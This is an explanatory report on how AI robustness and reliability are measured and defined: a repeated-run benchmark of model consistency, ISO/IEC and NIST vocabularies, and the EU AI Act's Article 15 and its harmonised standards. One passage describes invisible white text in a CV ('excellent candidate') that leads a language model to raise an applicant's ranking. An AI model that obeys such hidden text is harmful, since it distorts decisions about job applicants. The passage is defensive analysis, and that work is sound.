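Newer models come close to perfect accuracy on simple tasks, so researchers can test how inconsistent they still are on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that have different names, a different order of clauses or a different layout. A family stayed in the benchmark only if at least three out of four people solved its original question.

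The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. If a model is right on c of the six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Six correct runs give 1 and five give 5/15, or 0.33. The family score multiplies the results for the four questions, so it is the chance that 16 runs, four per question, are all correct. A model that makes a single mistake in its 24 runs on a family has an accuracy of 96% there but a family score of 0.33.

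| | Correct on one try | Correct on four tries at one question | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on families. About 73% of all wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

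### Which concept does the gap measure?

Kelly and colleagues call the gap one of reliability, by which they mean consistently giving correct answers. The gap has two parts. The drop from the first column to the second is a loss of consistency, since the question stays the same. That drop is only 0.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it almost always gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. The drop from the second column to the third comes from adding the variants, and is closer to a loss of robustness. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is correctness, the domain is the three variants, and the tolerance is zero. Some variants change the correct answer, so a model can't pass by repeating its earlier answer.

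Not all of the second loss should be attributed to rewording, because four unrelated questions would also be harder to get right than one. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the questions in a family were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, compared with the actual 80.5%. There is better evidence of sensitivity to small changes among the top 12 models, where 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. But the variant that failed may itself be harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. All the models together failed it on 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined.

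Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since nearly all of them solve at least one question in every family. But a model can do that with a single success on any of a family's four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra solved at least one question in every family, yet its chance of solving a given question at least once in four tries was 97.9%, so there were a few questions it almost never got right. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and a buyer can't fix those failures by running the model again.

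The gap is a poor measure of system reliability in the engineering sense, because the test has no period of use and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. An 86% family score therefore does not predict how often a model will fail on everyday requests. Both this prediction and the comparison with people raise questions of validity. Individual people working without calculators or other tools answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time. If they were equally accurate on the variants and their errors were independent, they would get all four questions right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or on repeated tries, so the results show that people find the questions easy, but they do not show that people are more reliable than the best models.

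The single-try score on questions a model has never seen already measures generalisation. The gap adds information about consistency and robustness to close variants, and anyone using it should report the loss from each separately.

### Is variation between runs a lack of robustness?

Some researchers use "robustness" for what Rabanser and colleagues call consistency. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, define a robust model as one whose performance varies little in response to random factors in how developers design and run it. They ran 186 experiments with image classifiers and models that forecast time series, such as electricity prices. In each experiment, they trained the same model 100 times and changed only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

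Average performance was a poor guide to this kind of robustness. Among image classifiers, it did not correlate with how much results varied, and among forecasting models it correlated moderately. The forecasting models also produced nearly three times as many unusually bad results. A developer who trains a model once and reports its score could have been lucky with the seed.

The two groups of researchers disagree about whether a random seed counts as a condition. If it does, stable performance across seeds is robustness, with the seed as the modifier. If randomness is part of how the system normally works, the conditions stay the same between runs, and stable performance is consistency. The second usage is clearer for agents, because rerunning an agent involves no deliberate change.

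The two studies also measure different kinds of variation. Rabanser and colleagues repeat tasks with one trained model, so a customer could see the same variation from one request to the next. Coakley and Gundersen compare 100 separately trained models. A hospital that buys one of them faces that variation only when the developer retrains the model, and evidence that one version gives the same answer every time would not show that the next version will be as good.

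## How do ISO and NIST define robustness, and do they agree?

ISO/IEC and NIST agree that a robust system keeps its level of performance when circumstances change. They disagree about which circumstances count, how robustness relates to reliability, and whether it includes resisting attacks or limiting harm. NIST took its wording from an ISO/IEC vocabulary, so several of these disagreements are between ISO/IEC's own documents.

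ISO/IEC has two relevant vocabularies. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) covers AI, and *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022) covers information technology in general. *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) arranges the qualities of an AI system in a hierarchy, which people can use to check whether a list of requirements is complete. *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020) is an older survey.

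ISO/IEC's 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) gives an overview of methods. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025) is the draft with the German speech recogniser. NIST defines robustness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework.

| Document | Date | Definition of robustness | Relation to reliability |
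|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | May 2020 | None in its list of terms | Robustness includes reliability, according to Wang and colleagues |
| TR 24029-1 | March 2021 | Ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | Two separate properties |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022 | The same | A separate clause for each |
| TS 5723 | July 2022 | Ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | Two separate characteristics of trustworthiness |
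| NIST framework | 2023 | The TS 5723 definition, for "robustness or generalizability" | Both come under "valid and reliable" |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | June 2023 | Degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" | Robustness is part of reliability |
| Draft 24029-3 | December 2025 | Ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | Cites the hierarchy in 25059 |

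### "Any circumstances" or "a variety of circumstances"

ISO/IEC published 22989 and TS 5723 in the same month. TS 5723 takes its definition of robustness from 22989 and records one change, from "any" to "a variety of". It gives no reason for the change, but the original wording, taken literally, is impossible to meet.

Suppose an X-ray classifier is right on 92 of every 100 patients. If a clinic saw only patients like the other 8, the classifier's accuracy there would be 0%. The mix of patients is a circumstance, so the classifier can't maintain its accuracy under any circumstances. Only a program that is equally accurate on every possible input could, such as a perfect program or one that decides by tossing a coin. Even these would fail in a power cut, and TR 24029-1 deliberately keeps the definition broad enough to include hardware failure.

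ISO/IEC 25059 replaces "ability" with "degree", which Wang and colleagues read as requiring something measurable. This avoids an all-or-nothing verdict, but the definition provides no scale. If the degree depends on the worst circumstance, every imperfect classifier gets the lowest score, because its accuracy would be zero on a group made up only of patients it misclassifies. If the degree is an average across circumstances, somebody has to choose the weights, and there is no obvious way to do that for everything that could happen.

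The phrase "a variety of circumstances" in TS 5723 is too easy to satisfy. The classifier in the earlier scanner example stayed within 3 points of its usual accuracy on scanners A and B, but not on scanner C. Two scanners count as a variety in ordinary English, so a developer who tested only A and B could call the classifier robust. TS 5723 also sets no limit on how far performance may drop. If "maintain" means no drop at all, the classifier fails on scanner A too.

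"Any circumstances" could be read charitably as whichever circumstances the user chooses, as in "pick any card". The draft of 24029-3 comes close to this reading, because it repeats the phrase but calls it a "general goal" and breaks it down into narrower properties that a tester can check. On this reading the two vocabularies nearly agree, and neither specifies the circumstances, so someone else has to choose them.

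### Performance or correct results

Wang and colleagues quote the 2022 draft of 25059 as referring to a "level of performance". The published version instead uses "functional correctness", which means how far a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". ISO/IEC explains that "performance" is a more general term. The word is also awkward here because the software quality model that 25059 extends already has a category called "performance efficiency", which includes speed and use of resources.

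The change affects which systems count as robust. Suppose a clinic's internet connection slows down, and an eye-screening result that used to take ten seconds takes ten minutes. If the results are as accurate as before, the system is fully robust under ISO/IEC 25059, and the delay is an efficiency problem. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the system's robustness depends on whether the tester counts speed as performance.

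The draft of 24029-3 defines performance as a quantitative measure of how well a system turns inputs into outputs, and notes that 25059 calls this functional correctness. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), the standard on formal methods, calls robustness "one of the key performance characteristics". Defining robustness as the ability to maintain performance is circular if robustness is part of performance.

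With either word, the definition leaves out the stability of single predictions and explanations, which Freiesleben and Grote's four-part scheme can include.

### Is robustness part of reliability?

ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability, alongside qualities such as fault tolerance and recoverability. Wang and colleagues report that TR 24028 and a 2021 draft of 22989 do the reverse, treating reliability as part of robustness. The published 22989 covers AI robustness and AI reliability in separate clauses under trustworthiness.

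Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "reliability", both of which appear in TS 5723. The cybersecurity definition is "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The engineering definition, used for systems, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". TR 24028 uses the cybersecurity definition, which mentions neither time nor conditions. The model behind 25059 is closer to the engineering definition, since Wang and colleagues describe reliability in that model as depending on specified functions, conditions and operating times.

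Either concept can include the other, depending on how they are defined. If reliability means behaving as intended in normal use, and robustness means doing so in all circumstances, a robust system must also be reliable. If reliability means performing as required under specified conditions, and those include unfamiliar scanners, then robustness to those scanners is part of reliability.

In general, though, neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a hospital requires 90% accuracy on its old scanner for a year, and its classifier achieves this. The classifier has been reliable under the given conditions, even though its accuracy would fall to 86% on scanner C. Now suppose a screening service has an 80% chance of getting through a week without a breakdown, whichever scanner the hospital uses. Its performance is stable, but a hospital that needs 99% would call it unreliable.

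Whether robustness is part of reliability still matters to people who write contracts. A buyer who asks for "reliability" as 25059 defines it is also asking for robustness, but under TS 5723 the buyer has to ask for each separately.

The text of 25059 also seems to contain a trace of the opposite hierarchy, in which reliability is part of robustness. Its list of circumstances in which a system should stay correct includes "environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability", followed by "attributes related to the proper operation of the system as intended by its developers". Neither makes sense as a circumstance. Reliability is also the category that contains robustness in this model, so it can hardly be a condition under which to test robustness.

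Wang and colleagues summarise TR 24028 in almost the same words, writing that robustness in that report encompasses resilience, reliability and possibly more attributes related to the proper operation of a system as its developers intended. Somebody probably turned this sentence into a list and lost its meaning. If so, the standard that makes robustness a part of reliability also contains a garbled version of the claim that robustness includes reliability.

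### What NIST adds to the definition

NIST discusses validation, reliability, accuracy and robustness together under the heading "valid and reliable". This resembles the hierarchy in 25059, but NIST does not treat robustness as part of reliability. It says that accuracy and robustness contribute to the validity and trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST defines validation in this passage but not validity, so readers have to guess what robustness contributes to.

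NIST also treats "generalizability" as a synonym for robustness, applying TS 5723's definition of robustness to "robustness or generalizability". This is a mistake in the classical sense of generalisation, because a model that does well on new patients from the same hospitals is not guaranteed to do well at other hospitals.

NIST probably means generalisation to new settings, since it warns in the same passage about systems that generalise poorly to data and settings beyond their training. That meaning is much closer to robustness but still narrower, because a system can also lose performance when a server overheats or a sensor breaks, which people wouldn't normally call a failure to generalise.

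NIST also includes generalisation under accuracy. It asks that measures of accuracy demonstrate external validity, which it explains as "generalizable beyond the training conditions". Test results for a classifier at a hospital outside its training data could therefore go under accuracy or robustness. One sensible way to divide them would be by expected use, since NIST wants accuracy measured on test sets that represent the "conditions of expected use" and extends robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated. Performance at a hospital where the developer plans to sell the classifier would then be a matter of accuracy, and performance in an unplanned use at a veterinary clinic would be a matter of robustness. NIST doesn't make this distinction explicitly, and calling robustness "generalizability" makes it harder to see.

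The passage also warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. This fits research on adversarial training, where models that resist attacks are usually less accurate on ordinary images. The warning is harder to reconcile with the rest of the passage, which makes generalisation a requirement for measuring accuracy and also uses it as another name for robustness.

NIST's most important addition is the requirement that a robust system minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting, which is a separate matter from how consistently the system performs. NIST also requires the system to perform "exactly as it does under expected uses". This is stricter than the definition NIST quotes, because "exactly" leaves no tolerance.

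Suppose a classifier sorts a radiologist's queue, so that a patient whose pneumonia it misses waits a few extra hours. A clinic without a radiologist then uses the same classifier to decide who can go home. Its sensitivity and specificity could be identical in both places, but the patients it misses at the clinic are sent home untreated. The classifier has maintained its performance but become much more dangerous, and no measure of accuracy would detect the added danger.

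The two requirements can also conflict. If the program detected that nobody was checking its results and withheld them, it would prevent those mistakes, but its performance across all the clinic's patients would fall to zero. The Fraunhofer catalogue avoids this problem by assessing robustness separately from the ability to intercept unsuitable inputs. NIST is right that people should care about both performance and harm, but it would be clearer to keep harm under safety or resilience, especially as NIST's description of resilience already includes the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully".

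### Attacks: robustness or security?

A small sticker that makes a classifier misread a stop sign would be a robustness problem under ISO/IEC 25059, which includes adversarial inputs among the circumstances a robust system must handle. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 also includes resistance to adversarial examples under in-domain robustness.

NIST mentions adversarial examples in its section on systems that are "secure and resilient". It says resilience relates to robustness but also covers unexpected or adversarial use of a model. Because the categories overlap, an organisation that follows NIST could reasonably report its attack tests under security and leave them out of its robustness report. Rabanser and colleagues also left attacks out of their robustness scores for agents. A buyer who compared a score that excludes attacks with one based on ISO/IEC 25059 could be comparing performance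 under typing errors with performance under deliberate attack.

### Why the documents differ

One cause is that 25059 extends an older standard, according to ISO/IEC. That standard, 25010, is a general quality model for software in which reliability was already a main category. Anyone extending a model has a strong reason to fit new qualities into its existing structure. The draft second edition, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), places all six added qualities, including transparency and robustness, within existing categories. Reliability already contained fault tolerance, which made it a natural place for robustness.

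The documents also come from different groups. SC 42, a subcommittee on AI, prepared TR 24028, 25059 and the 24029 series, and one of its working groups is responsible for 22989. An April 2022 ISO/IEC draft of TS 5723 has the name of a separate working group, WG 13, at the top. That group was writing for all of information technology. It chose the definitions that best fitted trustworthiness from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies, and sometimes kept more than one for the same term. This is why TS 5723 has two definitions of reliability, and partly why it differs from 22989 on robustness.

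SC 42 was responsible for both TR 24028 and 25059, which put robustness and reliability in opposite orders, so separate groups can't be the whole explanation. Timing may have contributed, since committees often write related documents in parallel and cite one another's drafts. 25059 cites clause 10.7 of TR 24028 for a discussion of robustness, but in the published report that discussion is in clause 9.7 and clause 10 is the conclusion. 25059 may therefore cite an earlier version.

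The need for consensus may also favour broad wording. A committee must first reach consensus on a draft international standard (ISO, 2026). That draft and the final draft each then need approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, so if 40 vote, 11 can block either one. Nearly every country can accept "any circumstances", but each could find something to object to in a list of circumstances. This incentive is only plausible, since none of these documents records why its committee chose the phrase. Technical reports and specifications, such as TR 24028 and TS 5723, can also have different approval rules.

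NIST's differences arose because it quoted TS 5723 and then added its own explanation. Its description of robustness probably mentions harm because NIST was writing guidance on managing risk, in which harm to people is the main concern.

### The case for a general definition

The best defence of these definitions is that nobody should use them alone. ISO/IEC presents 22989 as a document for use in developing other standards. A vocabulary has to cover chatbots, X-ray classifiers and braking systems, which fail in very different ways. A list of the relevant circumstances for all of them would never be complete and would soon be out of date.

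The more specific documents fill in many of the gaps. TR 24029-1 calls robustness evaluation "case-specific" and sets out six steps. The evaluator states the goals and chooses the metrics, plans the tests, conducts them, analyses the outcome, interprets it, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the evaluator returns to an earlier step, perhaps to plan new tests or change the goals and metrics. This flexibility is useful during development, but a final test needs goals fixed in advance.

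The standard on formal methods requires a domain with clearly defined attributes. ISO/IEC gives the example of face-detection software, where such attributes limit "any circumstances" to a range that somebody can check. Faces might have to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face visible. The software works best when the camera is level with the face, and gets worse when the camera views the face from more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below.

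The same standard calls a domain "bounded" if it contains a finite number of objects, but a bounded domain can still have too many inputs to test them all. A colour image of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 11,560 digits. A tester can only sample them, unless a formal proof covers the whole range at once.

The draft of 24029-3 requires organisations to document the intended domain, the unusual conditions they are considering and, where the method needs it, how the system should respond. Organisations must also set a threshold before the test. These requirements cover most of what the vocabulary leaves out.

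The defence works for a developer who follows one of these detailed standards, but not when someone quotes the general definition alone, as NIST did. The 24029 series also covers only neural networks, and defining the domain does not settle whether robustness is part of reliability.

A definition can also be general without being impossible to meet. The engineering definition of reliability applies to lamps, lifts and aircraft engines, but it refers to "a given time interval" and "given conditions", so anyone who uses it can see that they have to specify both. The draft of 24029-3 similarly defines stability in terms of "specified perturbations". Robustness could be defined in the same way, for example as the degree to which a system maintains a stated level of performance under specified changes in circumstances. This would be as broad as the present wording, and a claim that left out the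 circumstances would be visibly incomplete.

### Revisions under way

The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 has not changed since 2022. SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), the Slovenian edition published in July, reproduces the first edition with corrections from December 2025. Two amendments are in progress. SIST's *Koncepti in terminologija umetne inteligence* (2025) covers the first, which is about generative AI and was open for public comment until November 2025. The second began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a project page from the German standards body.

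The British standards body lists TS 5723 as current but under review. TR 24028 and TR 24029-1 remain in their first editions.

Member bodies voted on a draft of the second edition of 25059 between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. The draft keeps the definition of robustness word for word and still places robustness under reliability. The main changes in CEN's version are an update to match newer software standards, a model for the quality of AI services, and the addition of environmental sustainability. The conflict over hierarchy will continue in the next edition unless comments during the vote led to a change. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

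The text of 24029-3 quoted here is a draft for comment and approval, dated 8 December 2025. NIST has announced that it is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, but the 2023 wording on robustness was still on its website in July 2026.

### NIST's planned standard on testing

NIST is also working on how people evaluate AI systems, which may clarify the terminology more than another definition of robustness would. Its 2025 outline for a testing standard says that people use some key terms inconsistently, both within AI and compared with other fields. One example is "red teaming", which roughly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST is willing to leave harmless differences alone. For example, "test data" can keep its usual machine learning meaning as long as readers can distinguish it from testing as a form of evaluation.

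In the outline's map of the main concepts, evaluation is the broadest term and means determining whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria. Verification and validation are types of evaluation with different goals. Testing is one of many evaluation methods and requires a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for determining measurable characteristics.

| Activity | Place in NIST's map |
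|---|---|
| An organisation compares several software suppliers | Evaluation |
| A supplier checks a system against the client's specifications | Verification |
| A buyer checks that the system meets its business needs | Validation |
| An evaluator counts how many inputs from a dataset get the expected answer | Testing |

In this scheme, the interviews with nurses in Thai clinics would probably be evaluation but not testing. An organisation could also evaluate robustness through field trials and expert judgement, but it could only test robustness after defining it in measurable terms. NIST warns that some requirements can't become testable criteria. "Maintain performance under any circumstances" is a good example. An organisation could, however, test a requirement to "lose no more than 3 points of accuracy on these three scanners".

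The map does not resolve the disagreement over robustness, and the outline's initial list of terms to define does not include robustness. NIST plans to stay as close as possible to existing ISO/IEC definitions. This will be difficult for the reliability of an evaluation method, because neither definition of reliability in TS 5723 covers how consistent scores are when a test is repeated, so the new standard will probably need a third definition.

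NIST asked for comments by 12 September 2025 to inform its first public draft. It plans to submit the eventual text to the American committee that works with SC 42, which can then propose it as an international project. If SC 42 accepts, the usual consensus process will determine the wording, and NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

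## What does the EU AI Act require when it asks for robustness?

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but it neither defines the word nor sets a level. The two main groups of high-risk systems are those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and those in products, such as lifts, that are covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market.

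The binding duty is in Article 15. Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, explains what lawmakers had in mind. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text, which has five numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 15(1) | Systems must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle |
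| 15(2) | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness |
| 15(3) | Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
| 15(4) | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and those that keep learning need safeguards against feedback loops |
| 15(5) | Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance |

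Under Recital 74, the "appropriate" level of robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Turning that into a number requires further choices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question for providers about which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness. That is the right question, but the Act does not set a threshold.

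"Consistently" in paragraph 1 refers to the whole life of the system, so it is closer to reliability in the engineering sense than to getting the same result on repeated runs. It also applies to robustness. Suppose a classifier is 2 points less accurate on a new scanner than on the old one at launch, and 8 points less accurate after a software update. Its robustness has not been consistent, even if its accuracy on the old scanner is unchanged.

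Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy, but Article 13 largely makes up for this by requiring the instructions to also give the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to state the changes and the tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's definition, though providers choose both.

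Paragraphs 1 and 4 also set different standards. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Taken literally, paragraph 4 sets no limit, because a provider could nearly always add another backup server. The sensible reading is that it requires whatever resilience is feasible and proportionate for the system's purpose, but a provider who stops at an "appropriate" level can't be sure that a regulator will agree.

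### A description that goes beyond OOD performance

Article 3 of the Act defines dozens of terms, including the "performance of an AI system" (its ability to achieve its intended purpose), but not robustness. Tamponi and colleagues judge both the concept of robustness and the related provisions insufficiently specified.

The Act instead describes robustness. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervision agency, quotes much of Recital 75 in its guide to robustness. Under the recital, systems should be resilient to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that may result from limitations in the system or its environment. Its examples are errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations. An unfamiliar type of input would easily count as one of the "unexpected situations", so performance on out-of-distribution data is part of what lawmakers wanted, but several of their examples have little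 to do with it.

Backup plans are one way to make a system robust in the sense of paragraph 4. If a server fails and a backup takes over, the system has been robust even though its inputs have not changed. Testing its accuracy on unfamiliar data would not show whether it has a backup server.

Recital 75 also mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. A system that ranks job applications in English but passes Finnish ones to a recruiter unranked would be doing what the recital suggests. The recital therefore treats such mechanisms as a way to achieve robustness, while the Fraunhofer catalogue keeps them separate from robustness.

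The feedback loops in paragraph 4 are even less like an ordinary OOD test. They arise when a system keeps learning after launch and its own biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 job applicants have had a career break, and 30% of applicants would pass an interview whether or not they have had one. The system chooses 100 people to interview, but it picks only 10 of the 200 because it underrates applicants who have had a break.

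| | Applicants | Interviewed | Passed | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 200 | 10 | 3 | 1.5% |
| No career break | 800 | 90 | 27 | 3.4% |

If the company records everyone who did not pass an interview as unsuccessful, the next version learns that people with a career break succeed less than half as often. It will then select even fewer of them for interview. Testing on held-out data from the same records would not expose the problem, because a model that copied the bias would score well. To find it, the company would have to interview some applicants the system ranked low.

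AESIA's non-binding guide starts from a narrower idea. It describes one aim of robustness as preserving accuracy over the life cycle, especially on inputs that are within the system's domain but were not in the training or validation sets. This aim combines generalisation within the intended domain with stability over time. The guide then adds backup plans, safe interruption and continual learning, in line with the Act.

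One of the guide's worked examples is a program that detects false reports. The guide considers it especially serious for the program to classify a true report as false, since nobody would then deal with the report properly. To test the program, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random using a general Spanish vocabulary, and measures how the output varies. This procedure is clear and repeatable, and the Act doesn't supply one like it. But it replaces ten words in a 200-word report, and if one of them was "knife" or "yesterday", the altered report may describe a different event or make no sense. Somebody should therefore check a sample of the altered reports, and the provider should separately count the true reports that the program classifies as false after the changes.

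The guide also mixes two senses of reliability. It describes reliability in the statistical sense, as the consistency of a measure, and then cites ISO/IEC 25059 for the view that robustness is part of reliability. In that standard, however, reliability is a quality of the system.

### Accidents under one paragraph, attacks under another

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but Article 15 separates the two. Paragraph 4 covers accidental errors and faults, while paragraph 5 puts attacks, including adversarial examples, under cybersecurity.

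In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions of performance. They map the Act's "robustness" to what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness.

This translation is useful, but paragraph 5 covers confidentiality attacks as well as adversarial robustness. An attacker could extract applicants' personal data from a ranking system without changing any rankings, and no performance measure would then reveal the attack.

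The same file can come under either paragraph. Suppose a CV contains the words "excellent candidate" in invisible white text, and a language model reads them and moves the applicant up the ranking. This is an accident if the text was left over in a template the applicant downloaded, and an attack if the applicant added it on purpose. The system responds the same way in both cases, and a tester could check both with one file.

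Separating them still makes sense. Leftover text might turn up in one CV in a thousand, and its frequency does not depend on whether it works. But once a trick works, people share it, and they try a new one when the provider blocks it. An average over typical CVs is therefore a reasonable measure for accidents, but for attacks a tester has to search for the worst case.

The Act's preamble is less strict about the division. Recital 27, which lists ethical principles for AI, includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under "technical robustness and safety". Papers on the Act also differ in what they count as robustness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the same heading for everything from changes in data to attacks and broken components, and proposes stress tests, monitoring for drift and deliberately injecting faults. *Regulating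 AI Agents* (2026), in its discussion of misuse, describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working when users or third parties deliberately try to get round the safeguards, though a footnote limits this passage to adversarial robustness.

That wording is broader than the law's in one respect. Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a recruiter who works for the company using the system is neither unauthorised nor, on a natural reading, a third party. If the recruiter manipulates the rankings to favour a friend, paragraph 4 may fit better, since it covers faults and inconsistencies that arise from a system's interaction with people, though lawyers could argue either way.

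A provider therefore has to check what the researchers changed before using a research result on "robustness" as evidence for the Act's robustness requirement. A score for resistance to typing errors is evidence for paragraph 4, while one for resistance to adversarial examples is evidence for paragraph 5.

### How a committee's definition acquires legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the standards organisations to write a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. That publication gives companies that follow the standard a legal "presumption of conformity".

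Suppose a cited standard counted a recruitment system as robust if typing errors in CVs lowered its accuracy by no more than 3 points. A provider whose system lost 2 points could rely on the standard, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why the system broke the law. A provider whose system lost 4 points could still comply with the Act, because using the standard is voluntary, but it would have to argue for itself that this level of robustness was appropriate. The standard would give neither provider a presumption of conformity on feedback loops, because it covered only typing errors.

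In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about building material in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The court also expected the Commission to monitor the drafting of such standards closely. Seven Commission officials observe the AI committee, JTC 21, without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of its drafts. But the Commission maintains that it cannot interfere with technical content if the drafting follows EU law and the standard meets the legal requirements. So if the committee chose between two reasonable definitions of robustness, it would largely decide which one had legal effect. After a standard is cited, EU member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

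The Commission's request gives the committee little help in defining robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from a project that supports European participation in standards work, lists accuracy as item 6 of the request and robustness as item 7. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists cybersecurity as a further item. For robustness, the Commission asked in 2023 for specifications that take account of relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies, and of the system's interactions with its environment. This is close to the wording of Article 15(4), so the committee still had to settle the definition.

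### The position at the end of 2026

No provider has to meet Article 15 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

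Late standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one in August. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of the Act's first harmonised standard in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work and keeps records. Following it gives a company no presumption that its system is robust.

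The standard on robustness is at a much earlier stage, and its number has changed. AESIA's guide, from December 2025, refers readers to prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard titled "Accuracy and robustness". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists the same number under the title "Transparency". The German standards body lists accuracy and robustness separately, as Parts 4 and 5.

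| Number | Subject | Latest listing |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | DIN lists a draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | StandICT.eu lists it as a draft |

The committee has apparently split the old draft, although the catalogues don't record the split. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 2 still combines the old title with a summary about transparency. Anyone who cited "prEN 18229-2" in a contract in 2025 to require a robust system may need to check what the number now refers to.

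DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 5 lists no summary or draft, so the best clues to what Part 5 will contain come from related documents. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the Serbian standards body's entry for the old joint draft, describes high-level requirements for all sectors and a method of adapting them to particular users and applications. The new draft on accuracy also covers terms, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. If Part 5 follows the same approach, it will probably guide providers in choosing a threshold rather than set one.

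The draft cybersecurity standard follows the Act's division. Its entry in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists poisoned training data, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, in nearly the same words as Article 15(5). A provider who wants a presumption of conformity for all the changes that researchers study under "robustness" will therefore need to meet two standards.

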